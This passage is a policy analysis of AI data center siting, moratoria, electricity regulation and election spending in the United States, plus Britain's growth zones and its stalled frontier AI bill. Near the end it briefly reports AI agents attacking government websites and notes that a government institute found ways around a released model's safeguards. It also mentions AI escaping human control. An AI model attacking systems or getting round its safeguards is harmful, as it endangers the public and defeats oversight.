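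In return, the departments were to write conditions into the leases. A company would have to secure enough new clean generation to match the data center's use hour by hour, so it could not count solar power from midday against electricity it used at night. The supply would have to be in place when the data center opened, a deadline that the 2026 Ratepayer Protection Pledge does not include. The company would also pay for transmission lines and environmental reviews, and pay fair market value for the land.

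Two other conditions concerned AI safety. The first required companies to follow security standards for protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model. The second required whoever owned or operated the data center to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, a federal body within the Commerce Department. The memorandum would provide for joint research and evaluations to assess "national-security or other significant risks".

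The evaluations would have covered models that a company ran or stored at the site, even if it had trained them elsewhere. But Biden set no test that a model had to pass and gave the institute no power to block a release. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing, so the company they rent from could have signed the memorandum instead of the one that made the model. The departments also had to impose the terms only as far as they judged them consistent with national defense and their own authority.

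President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, about three weeks after the deadline for choosing the winning companies. His replacement, Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), still offers federal land and adds possible loans, grants and tax incentives for projects that need more than 100 megawatts or involve at least $500 million in investment. The power equipment it favors includes gas turbines and coal and nuclear equipment.

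Trump's order, which revoked the earlier one, does not require clean power or model evaluations. It keeps most of the benefits the government had offered developers but drops most of the conditions. An agency could still write safety terms into a lease, but the president no longer asks it to.

### A halt that Congress would have to end

On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill to stop all construction and upgrading of AI data centers, including projects already under way. The Senate bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale". It also covers data centers above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or very high power per rack, so a company could not avoid the moratorium by calling its building an ordinary cloud facility.

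The halt would last until Congress passed laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and do not threaten "the future of humanity"
- workers share in AI's economic gains, with policies to prevent job losses
- new data centers do not raise consumers' bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs and need the consent of nearby communities

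Requiring approval before release would be much stricter than California's SB 53, which lets each company write its own safety plan, or the June 2026 House draft, which relied on audits. But a law on model approval alone would not end the halt, because Congress would also have to deal with jobs and data centers.

One of the laws would also have to state explicitly that it ends the halt. Otherwise, a company could claim that some weak law had met the conditions and resume building. A later Congress could still repeal the halt without meeting any of the conditions.

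The bill would mainly change what happens when Congress does nothing. Data center construction can now continue while Congress is deadlocked over AI safety, which suits developers. Under the bill, construction would stop until Congress acted. Developers might then accept a safety law or lobby for repeal, and either would normally need 60 votes in the Senate.

In the bill's findings, Sanders quotes the heads of AI companies in support of a pause. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support one if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. These statements support the bill less than Sanders suggests, because an American law cannot by itself meet either man's condition. Sanders also cites a 2023 open letter whose signers asked for a pause in training the most powerful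 systems, but the bill would stop data center construction, not training.

To address foreign competition, the bill would ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have laws on all of these subjects, so the ban would at first apply to most American allies.

The Energy Secretary would have to publish quarterly reports on each AI data center. The bill requires them to cover eleven subjects, including water, noise, cooling chemicals and wages, but not the models that companies train there. The government could therefore learn very little during the halt about the systems that the sponsors consider dangerous.

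Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors, according to *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). The March announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), listed "the future of humanity" among the things at risk. The same passage in the June announcement refers instead to "long-term economic and social stability."

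NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production* called the idea a "near-impossible sell" in Congress. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said a moratorium "would be idiocy" because China would move faster. Sanders blamed the industry's political spending for Congress's inaction on AI. Cama also thought lobbying was helping to prevent a national halt, but by late July neither party's leaders had endorsed one, so lobbyists had little to defeat.

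### New York's pause

New York became the first state to pause large data centers when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on July 14, 2026, after the legislature had passed a broader bill. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) reports that the order stops the state's environmental agency from issuing discretionary permits for data centers able to use 50 megawatts or more until another state agency finishes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul expects the study to take up to a year, but the order has no deadline.

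Data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research are exempt. Projects are also exempt if the agency had declared their applications complete by July 14 or if they need only local approvals.

The legislature's bill would apply to data centers of 20 megawatts or more and create separate electricity and water rates for large ones. It passed the Senate by 44 to 16 and the Assembly by 102 to 39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. State Senator Gonzalez (2026) noted in *New York still needs more AI regulation* that the bill was still awaiting Hochul's signature in mid-October.

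Hochul did not cite AI safety as a reason for the pause. The order says that everyday New Yorkers should not pay for grid upgrades that large customers need, and cites nearly 12 gigawatts of data center requests in the grid operator's queue. At the signing, she also cited land, noise and water, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*.

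New York was well placed to connect the two subjects because it also has a frontier safety law, the RAISE Act. In September, Hochul announced the first full-time hire at the state's new AI oversight office and said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). AI developers had to register with the state from November (WRFA, 2026, *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*). Hochul supported both policies and could have told developers that permits would depend on their safety record. She kept the policies separate, and the pause will end when the study does, regardless of what developers have done about their models.

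New York would also have had limited leverage. The New York and New Jersey market had 657 megawatts of data centers in operation at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 in Virginia. The queue is larger, at 12 gigawatts, but about 2.3 gigawatts would remain if it shrank as much as Ohio's did when AEP asked for commitments.

Maine's legislature had approved a moratorium in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a data center in a town that had struggled since its mill closed, according to Izaguirre (2026), in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*. Lindblom's theory predicts this kind of decision, in which the prospect of a single investment is enough to make a governor reject a bill.

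### Local moratoria

Many cities and counties have paused data center development without waiting for their states. By August 2026, most states had at least one local pause, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). Most of these pauses are temporary, to give officials time to write standards.

Nobody has a reliable total of local data center moratoria. S&P Global reported that the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, counted 54 in late July. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reports that the National League of Cities found at least 76 local governments that had tried to adopt a moratorium or ban. Most had succeeded, and three had permanent bans. But a Georgia Tech tracker found almost 40 in Georgia alone. In September, a company that monitors local government meetings counted 632, according to *Data Center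 Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026). The smaller totals are probably too low, and the largest may use a looser definition.

The local motives resemble Hochul's. Charlotte, North Carolina, for example, adopted a 150-day moratorium because of concern about electricity and water prices.

### The argument for using sites and power

A government can enforce AI safety rules only if it can find the companies they apply to and deny them something they need. Software is easy to copy and move, and an outsider may not know that a company is training a dangerous model. But a 500-megawatt data center is hard to hide, and its developer has to ask a utility for power, often years before the center opens.

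Power is also scarce, so a developer waiting years for a grid connection has a strong reason to accept conditions that would let it start sooner. Local governments can already legally refuse projects, since they have "significant authority" over approvals, according to the AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*.

Developers accept conditions that have little to do with electricity. St. Louis negotiated about $15 million in benefits for one proposed data center, including money for digital inclusion and transportation, along with targets for hiring and transparency. A city could ask for model evaluations in a similar agreement. Because its planners could not judge the results themselves, they could require a report from a qualified auditor, much as Biden's order relied on the AI Safety Institute.

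A city that imposed such a condition, instead of negotiating it, would be on weaker legal ground. It would probably have to explain in court what model testing has to do with land use, and a developer could argue that the city was really regulating AI. The federal government has more freedom as a landlord because a company that dislikes the terms of a lease can build on private land, though that option also limits what the government can demand.

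### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that developers will build elsewhere. A developer that New York turns away can build in Virginia and still sell its models to New Yorkers. The RAISE Act would still apply to that developer, so site conditions are a poor substitute for a state safety law and are most useful as a backup if Congress overrides that law.

A national halt would stop companies from moving between states, but not from building abroad. The sponsors address this with the export ban, which would make it hard for American companies to equip data centers overseas. The ban would not stop China from using its own chips, so it only partly answers Warner's objection. How much that matters depends on how far a shortage of American chips holds back Chinese developers, and the ban would make that shortage worse.

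Opponents of data centers also want different things. The local moratoria mostly concern utility bills, water and neighborhoods. Developers can address many of these concerns with money, as the pledge and the St. Louis agreement show. If they did, people who worry about AI safety would lose most of their allies. Unions are already at odds with the movement. The bill promises union jobs after the halt, but the head of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union said New York's pause "kills good-paying union jobs" now.

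The sponsors can reply that they put all the demands into one bill so that nobody can settle separately. This works only if the coalition is large enough to pass the bill, and nine House cosponsors are far from enough. The House almost unanimously passed H.R. 9340, which dealt only with electricity bills.

A third objection is that a halt does not make existing models safer. Companies could keep selling them and train new ones in the data centers they already have. Suppose a developer has 2,000 megawatts and uses 200 to train its largest model. During a halt, it could serve fewer customers and use 1,000 megawatts to train the next one, a fivefold increase without new construction.

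This objection is right about the direct effect. A halt would slow the growth of computing power, which might gain some time, but its main value is the pressure it would put on Congress. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that moratoria work only if governments use the time to gather data and make the industry more transparent. New York's study meets that standard for electricity and water, but neither New York's pause nor the Sanders bill sets up a comparable study of AI models.

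### What the companies proposed in November 2026

AI companies have themselves proposed slowing down. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

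The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text.

Neither proposal uses electricity or data center capacity as its limit. The table compares them with the three government measures.

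| Measure | What waits | Until | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14141 | Leases on federal land | The company accepts security standards and model evaluations | Trump revoked it in July 2025 |
| Moratorium Act | Building and upgrading AI data centers | Congress passes laws on AI products, workers and data centers, and ends the halt | Introduced in 2026 |
| New York's order | State permits for data centers of 50 MW or more | The state finishes its environmental study | Began in July 2026 |
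| Anthropic | Training of its next model | January 2027 at the earliest | Anthropic's own decision |
| OpenAI | Models beyond an agreed level of ability | The company shows adequate safeguards | Proposal |

A limit on power has one clear advantage because a utility can read the meter. Outsiders cannot check a model's perplexity unless they have access to the model or trust the company's figures. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic also objected, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

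Electricity is a crude measure of danger. Data centers use power to answer customers' questions as well as to train models, and the same amount of power supports more computing and training each year. If chips and training methods together became twice as efficient every year, a developer limited to 500 megawatts could do as much training in the third year as 2,000 megawatts would have allowed in the first. The limit would have to fall steadily to hold back the most capable models.

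The companies may have had this problem in mind, or they may not want limits on their construction plans. Their proposals let them keep building data centers while they slow AI development. During a six-week delay, Anthropic can use its chips for existing models, so the delay costs it much less than a halt in construction would.

### Leverage in the government's hands

Biden's order is the only case so far in which a government attached AI safety conditions to a data center site, so the reverse channel has been used for AI safety only briefly. The order openly exchanged land for evaluations, with the aim of strengthening safety rules instead of weakening them. The Moratorium Act would use both the reverse channel and bundling, since it covers household bills and model approval together. New York used the reverse channel only for electricity and the environment.

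There is no sign of crowding out in New York, where Hochul set up the AI oversight office while the pause was in force. Maine shows how the economic promise of an AI data center can defeat a restriction, but the bill Mills vetoed concerned construction, not AI safety.

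## Electricity bills and AI money in the 2025 and 2026 elections

Georgia's voters elect the five commissioners who approve power plants for data centers. They voted out two in November 2025 and gave Democrats control of the commission a year later. Investors and executives from the AI industry put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 congressional elections, where their main concern was AI regulation.

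### Georgia's commission elections

The Georgia Public Service Commission regulates Georgia Power, which has 2.3 million customers. Before the 2025 election, all five commissioners were Republicans. The commission had approved six rate increases in three years, adding $43 a month to the average household's bill, according to *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights* (Swartz, 2026).

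To prepare for data centers, the commission also adopted rules in 2025 that let Georgia Power require minimum payments and long contracts from very large customers. It agreed that the utility could propose at least 6,000 megawatts of new supply for 2029 to 2031, and up to 8,500 if it showed the need, according to a newsletter from the Georgia Public Service Commission.

The Democrats, Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard, campaigned on power bills and each won by about 400,000 votes. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Contest Results Comparison* (2025) records 1.58 million ballots. Turnout was about 22% of registered voters, and 30% of 2024 presidential turnout, as Amy (2025) noted in *Democrats had such a big election night they even booted Republicans out*.

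Republicans called the result a fluke because city elections in Atlanta and elsewhere had drawn Democrats to the polls in an off year. But the Democrats also won Columbia County, an Augusta suburb that Trump had carried by 62% to 37%. They won again in 2026, though by about half the margin, when more than two and a half times as many people voted.

| Contest | Democrat | Republican | Margin | Votes |
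|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, District 2 | Alicia Johnson, 62.7% | Tim Echols, 37.3% | 25 points | 1.56 million |
| 2025, District 3 | Peter Hubbard, 62.9% | Fitz Johnson, 37.1% | 26 points | 1.56 million |
| 2026, District 3 | Peter Hubbard, 56.4% | Fitz Johnson, 43.6% | 13 points | 4.15 million |
| 2026, District 5 | Shelia Edwards, 55.3% | Josh Tolbert, 44.7% | 11 points | 4.16 million |

Voters in 2025 were mainly judging Georgia Power. Its bills had risen because of natural gas prices and construction, including the two new Vogtle reactors. AI data centers contributed little to the increase.

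### What the commission did after the vote

Environmental groups asked the commission to postpone its decision on Georgia Power's expansion until the new members took office in January. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported that the chairman, Jason Shaw, refused because the schedule had been set months earlier and the commission had already heard much of the testimony.

On December 19, less than two weeks before the Democrats took office, all five Republicans on the Georgia Public Service Commission voted to let Georgia Power add 9,885 megawatts, mostly for data centers and other large customers. Some estimates put the cost as high as $60 billion. The commission's staff had worried that the utility did not have contracts for all of the new demand, so Georgia Power agreed to cover any shortfall from 2029 to 2031. According to the commission's *Georgia PSC Commissioners Approve Agreement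 for New Power Infrastructure* (2025), the agreement protects existing customers even if the data centers are never built.

Hubbard objected that the guarantee lasts three years, while some of the gas plants should run for at least 45. Louisiana's customers face the same problem with Meta's 15-year contract. In February 2026 the Georgia commission voted three to two, along party lines, not to reconsider its approval of new power plants, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia regulators won’t revisit approval of new power plants for data centers* (2026).

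In August the commission's staff, rather than its elected members, approved Georgia Power's contract to supply an OpenAI campus near Savannah with up to 3,200 megawatts, equal to about a third of the December expansion. The two Democratic commissioners had called the contract risky for households, according to *Georgia Power deal to serve $20B OpenAI data center* (Kann, 2026).

In return, Georgia Power promised not to charge other customers if OpenAI or another data center operator ended its contract early. It also promised $15 a month of "downward pressure" on the average household bill from 2029 to 2031, up from the $8.50 it had offered in December. *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* (Kann and Swartz, 2026) explains that this does not guarantee a lower bill. If other costs added $40 a month, for example, households would still pay $25 more.

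The public saw only a heavily redacted contract, without its energy prices or construction costs, according to *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait* (Sanders, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check the $15 figure or work out what OpenAI would owe if it left.

### The 2026 commission campaign

Outside groups spent more than $5 million on the two commission seats in 2026. More than $3 million came from pro-industry groups supporting Tolbert, the Republican who lost to Edwards. Climate groups raised more than $2 million for Hubbard, Edwards and other Democrats. They argued that bills were too high and blamed gas pipelines and fossil fuel plants.

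Much of Tolbert's support came from unnamed donors, according to Landers (2026), *Unnamed donors pump money into Georgia Public Service Commission race*. AI companies had an interest in the result, but so did the utility and its suppliers and builders. There is no public evidence that an AI company contributed.

A Quantus Insights poll of 815 likely voters, taken from July 29 to August 1, found both races nearly tied, with a fifth of voters undecided. Both Democrats won comfortably, but the OpenAI contract is only one possible reason. Democrats won all ten statewide races in Georgia that November, so they might have taken the commission even without anger about data centers.

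Hubbard says the new majority will open an "affordability docket", a series of hearings on why bills are high. It also plans to challenge Georgia Power's gas plants for data centers, according to Canary Media's *New Dem regulators plan to take on Georgia Power’s data center gas*. The commission said in December 2025 that it could reverse its approvals if the data center contracts were not signed. OpenAI's contract makes that harder, because Georgia Power can now cite a customer.

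### Who paid for the AI campaigns

Most of the AI money in the congressional elections went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate with candidates. These super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The largest network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a national law that overrides state AI laws. Its largest donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

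Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the money not be spent on elections. That condition limits Anthropic's direct role, though its donation may have freed other money for campaigns.

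Both networks have one arm for each party. Their stated aims concern AI regulation, and neither network appears to have campaigned for a particular electricity policy.

### Where the money went

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, more than two-fifths of it on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. One of the candidates there was Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's frontier safety law. Leading the Future opposed him and Public First supported him.

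Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future's spending may still have shown other legislators that writing an AI safety law can attract millions of dollars in opposition.

The table covers that race and some of the competitive November contests. Most of the November figures come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | AI-funded spending | Result |
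|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Bores; Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Groups linked to Leading the Future: $4.1 to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
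| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger AI rules: $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost in November |
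| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |

Democrats won every November race in the table except Nebraska's, whichever side the AI groups took. The national swing toward Democrats explains this better than anything the groups did. Public First opposed Evans, who lost, but it also backed Marques, who lost too.

Win rates are even less informative. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) shows how backing safe candidates inflates a committee's win rate. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, supported the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

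### What the advertisements were about

Federal spending reports show which candidate a group supported or opposed, but not what its advertisements said. White describes one that Alliance for a Better Future ran in Kansas, which promoted AI and warned that politicians such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". The two sponsored the bill to halt data center construction, so a voter could have taken the advertisement to be about AI rules, data centers or both. The group spent only $81,000 in the state, and the candidate it supported, Senator Roger Marshall, lost.

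In South Carolina, the Democrat, Annie Andrews, attacked her opponent, who had AI money, over data centers, using the nickname "Data Center Darline." Andrews won.

On the same night, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Such measures are likely to appear where residents already object to data centers, so the results probably exaggerate national opposition. But Gallup's national poll also found a large majority against building them.

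### What the new Congress changes

Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow 2026). The new Congress takes office in January 2027. Until then, Brett Guthrie remains chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles both energy and AI legislation. Frank Pallone, its senior Democrat, will likely succeed him.

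In June Pallone called for a national moratorium on data center construction. By July he was describing the moratorium as a threat he would turn to if he first sought federal rules on pollution, siting and household bills and failed to get them, according to *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026). He said local opposition had persuaded him. About half a dozen towns in his New Jersey district had recently paused or rejected data centers.

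Pallone's staff had met with Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and others to ask about energy use, environmental effects and community relations. Model safety was not among these subjects, although his committee could write rules on that too.

Democratic leaders have not endorsed a moratorium. Chuck Schumer said in July that data centers must pay their fair share, but that Senate Democrats had not said, "Don't build data centers." Kathy Castor, the Democratic sponsor of H.R. 9340, the House electricity bill, also opposes stopping construction. Her bill will expire with the current Congress unless the Senate passes it in December. The bill was popular, but its Republican sponsor, Evans, and Jon Husted, who tried to get it through the Senate, both lost their seats.

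The election probably hurts the companies that want Congress to override state AI laws. House Democrats rejected the June draft that would have done so, and they will now control the House schedule. A federal safety law would still need 60 votes in the Senate and could be vetoed.

### Whether electricity made the companies stronger

OpenAI's contract is the best evidence that electricity strengthened an AI company in Georgia. Less than a year after voters punished the commission over power bills, OpenAI got 3,200 megawatts. But Georgia Power wanted the customer and had itself requested the December expansion. As in Louisiana, the AI company benefited from an ally that already knew the regulators.

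There is more evidence that data centers made the companies a target. Before the election, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". He also cited fears about jobs and human extinction, so electricity was only part of the problem. In October, Sam Altman of OpenAI said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

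The networks may also have chosen safe seats because small donations there buy goodwill, as Fairshake's did. If Claypool is right, though, anger about data centers has weakened the campaign against state safety laws, because legislators have less to fear from a group that avoids close races.

Sunk commitments are the clearest of the six channels here, since OpenAI has added a very large power contract in Georgia. Shared machinery is harder to find, because Leading the Future worked on AI rules and the donors behind Tolbert are mostly unknown. *Outside groups spend millions on Georgia legislative races* (Wickert, 2026) reports that conservative groups, some funded by California's tech industry, spent $3.6 million on the state's legislative races. This shows that tech money reached state politics, but not whether it was meant to affect electricity, AI rules or something else.

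Pallone's threat of a moratorium is an example of the reverse channel, though he has tied it to pollution, siting and electricity bills. Data centers drew so much of the public's attention to AI that they may have crowded out other AI issues, but the New York primary centered largely on a safety law. No candidate or company is known to have traded electricity for AI safety rules, and the ballot measures on data centers did not include such rules.

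## Britain: AI investment, power supply and a delayed AI safety bill

In the American cases, the officials who decided on power for data centers rarely had any say over AI safety rules. Britain's national government deals with both, so a deal linking the two would be easier to arrange. One minister, Kanishka Narayan, has promoted data centers and responded to calls for a law on the most capable AI models. The government said in July 2025 that it would introduce AI legislation. By December 2026 it had not done so, and the business secretary had publicly opposed a law on frontier AI.

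### Growth zones and the shortage of grid connections

The government's main offer to data center companies is the AI Growth Zone, an area where it speeds up planning decisions and permits. Mayors and local councils draw up bids for the zones. Narayan told MPs in July 2026 that the program had attracted more than £28 billion of private investment with almost no public money, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He described zones in north-east England, Scotland, south Wales and north Wales, and at Culham, home of the government's nuclear fusion agency. The north Wales plan relies partly on small modular reactors.

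Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, has argued that the zones give American companies cut-price electricity. If so, other customers or taxpayers probably cover some of the difference. Narayan answered that Britain cannot build its own AI companies without computing power. He said the United States has 75% of the world's data center capacity and Britain "barely features".

Faster permits do not help a data center that cannot get electricity. The government set up the AI Energy Council, where ministers meet energy and technology companies, to address this. In February 2026 an official complained to The Spectator that Ed Miliband, the energy secretary, kept refusing to give data centers priority for grid connections. Miliband had a 2030 clean energy target to meet and preferred to connect wind farms, which add supply. The official was anonymous and frustrated, so Miliband might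 describe the meetings differently.

In October 2026 Microsoft withdrew as the main customer for Britain's largest planned AI supercomputer, which the data center company Nscale wants to build in Essex. Microsoft was the only customer Nscale had announced, Collins (2026) reported in *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*. The grid might not supply enough power there until the early to mid-2030s, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Abandons UK AI Supercomputer As Grid Struggles to Keep Up* (2026). Nscale's planned campus in West Virginia would avoid this problem by having its own power plant.

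### What the developers offered

OpenAI announced Stargate UK, a data center project with Nvidia and Nscale, in September 2025. It planned to install 8,000 AI processors in north-east England and perhaps 31,000 eventually, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). If each processor and its cooling used 2 kilowatts, the first stage would need 16 megawatts and the full project 62 megawatts. OpenAI's later contract in Georgia is for up to 3,200 megawatts.

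The project mattered more to the government than its size suggests. It was part of a technology agreement with the United States and was meant to let British users process sensitive data without sending it abroad, according to Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment*. But OpenAI may not have planned it in much detail. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* that, according to the Guardian, the company had apparently never visited a key site before the announcement.

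Anthropic's agreement with the UK government covers the use of AI in public services and the responsible development of AI. Separately, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind let the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) test their models before release, though AISI has no legal power to require this.

Infrastructure and safety testing were separate, so a company could withdraw from one and continue with the other. OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026, but AISI still tested its GPT-6 Astra model before release in September, according to a government statement in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

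### Why OpenAI paused Stargate UK

On April 9, 2026, OpenAI said it would go ahead with Stargate UK under "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The Next Web identified the regulation as copyright law. In Britain, developers may train models only on material they own or have a license to use.

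OpenAI probably did not mean AI safety rules, because there was no bill to object to. Two months earlier Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who wants an AI law, had complained that ministers had published neither a draft nor a consultation (Holmes (2026), in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*). OpenAI therefore openly tied its investment to electricity and copyright, but not to safety.

The company also had reasons unrelated to Britain. Bloomberg reported that it was cutting back ambitious spending plans before selling shares to the public. Semafor's *OpenAI pauses UK Stargate project* reported that it had also decided not to expand its main Stargate site in Texas and had closed its AI video app. Saving money cannot be the whole explanation, since the company was still willing to expand where a utility could supply the power, and went ahead with its Georgia contract that August.

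The pause resembles the capital strikes of the Obama years, in which companies withheld investment. If OpenAI was attempting one, it had little success. An opposition politician called the pause a "wake-up call" for the government, and Narayan defended the growth zones in July as "foundational". But in late September he still described copyright law as a barrier to training large language models in Britain.

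### The promised law

The Labour Party promised in its manifesto to regulate the most capable models. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, wanted to replace voluntary codes with legal duties and make developers release their safety data, according to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*. In June 2025 an MP asked whether the government would require testing before release. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied in July that the government "will bring forward AI legislation", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

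The government generally holds that regulators should deal with most AI where people use it, for example under employment or product safety rules. In a Commons debate in December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025), the MP Iqbal Mohamed objected that existing enforcement suits services that people provide, because inspectors can audit those services, and that nothing equivalent exists for AI tools. Regulation at the point of use also does little about a model that causes harm before anyone sells it.

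By mid-2026 Narayan had stopped presenting a law as the goal. He told the committee in July that legislation was "secondary" to getting access to models before release, though he did not rule it out. In a Lords debate in June, a speaker blamed the hesitation on fear of impeding growth, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

Pressure grew in September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about human extinction and reports emerged of AI agents attacking government websites. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that could escape human control, but was "exploring" narrower measures. A spokesperson said ministers should not assume existing rules would always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*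 (2026). Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

Days later, at Labour's conference, he said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centers to build one, and that copyright law made it illegal to train the kind of model required. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

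These were the same two obstacles that OpenAI had cited in April. Narayan was treating a power shortage as a safety measure while running a program meant to end it. Breese reports that John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told the website Tech Policy Press that Narayan was also "overstating the position" about the law, because a developer that trains on unlicensed material mainly risks a civil lawsuit.

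Despite both obstacles, a developer can still train a model abroad and sell it in Britain. The photo agency Getty Images dropped part of its copyright case against the British company Stability AI after accepting that there was no evidence of training in Britain.

On November 18 the same committee of MPs, now with a wider remit as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It found ten gaps in Britain's rules, including that AISI has no legal right to test models, developers have no duty to report incidents, and there is no power to stop a release. The committee recommended closing all ten and adding a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

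The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a frontier AI law on December 6. He said Britain could not simply "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also opposed making pre-release tests a legal requirement. His main worry was that a law might mean Britain "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*).

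### The fear of losing access to models

Officials similarly feared that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a regulator. AISI was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). By the government's count, it has tested more than 30 models, and some developers changed theirs before release because of what it found (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*).

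The access has been incomplete. The table draws on Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP who questioned Narayan in July, and on later government and press accounts.

| Model | Did AISI test it before release? | Reported limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Yes | Could not verify the effectiveness of the final configuration |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Yes | Interim results from a shortened testing period |
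| Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | No | Anthropic gave no public explanation |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Yes | None reported |

Narayan disputed Maynard's account and said AISI had run a fairly full set of evaluations, but he accepted that it could not stop a release. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a speaker in the Lords said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards on Fable 5 and that Anthropic had released the model anyway.

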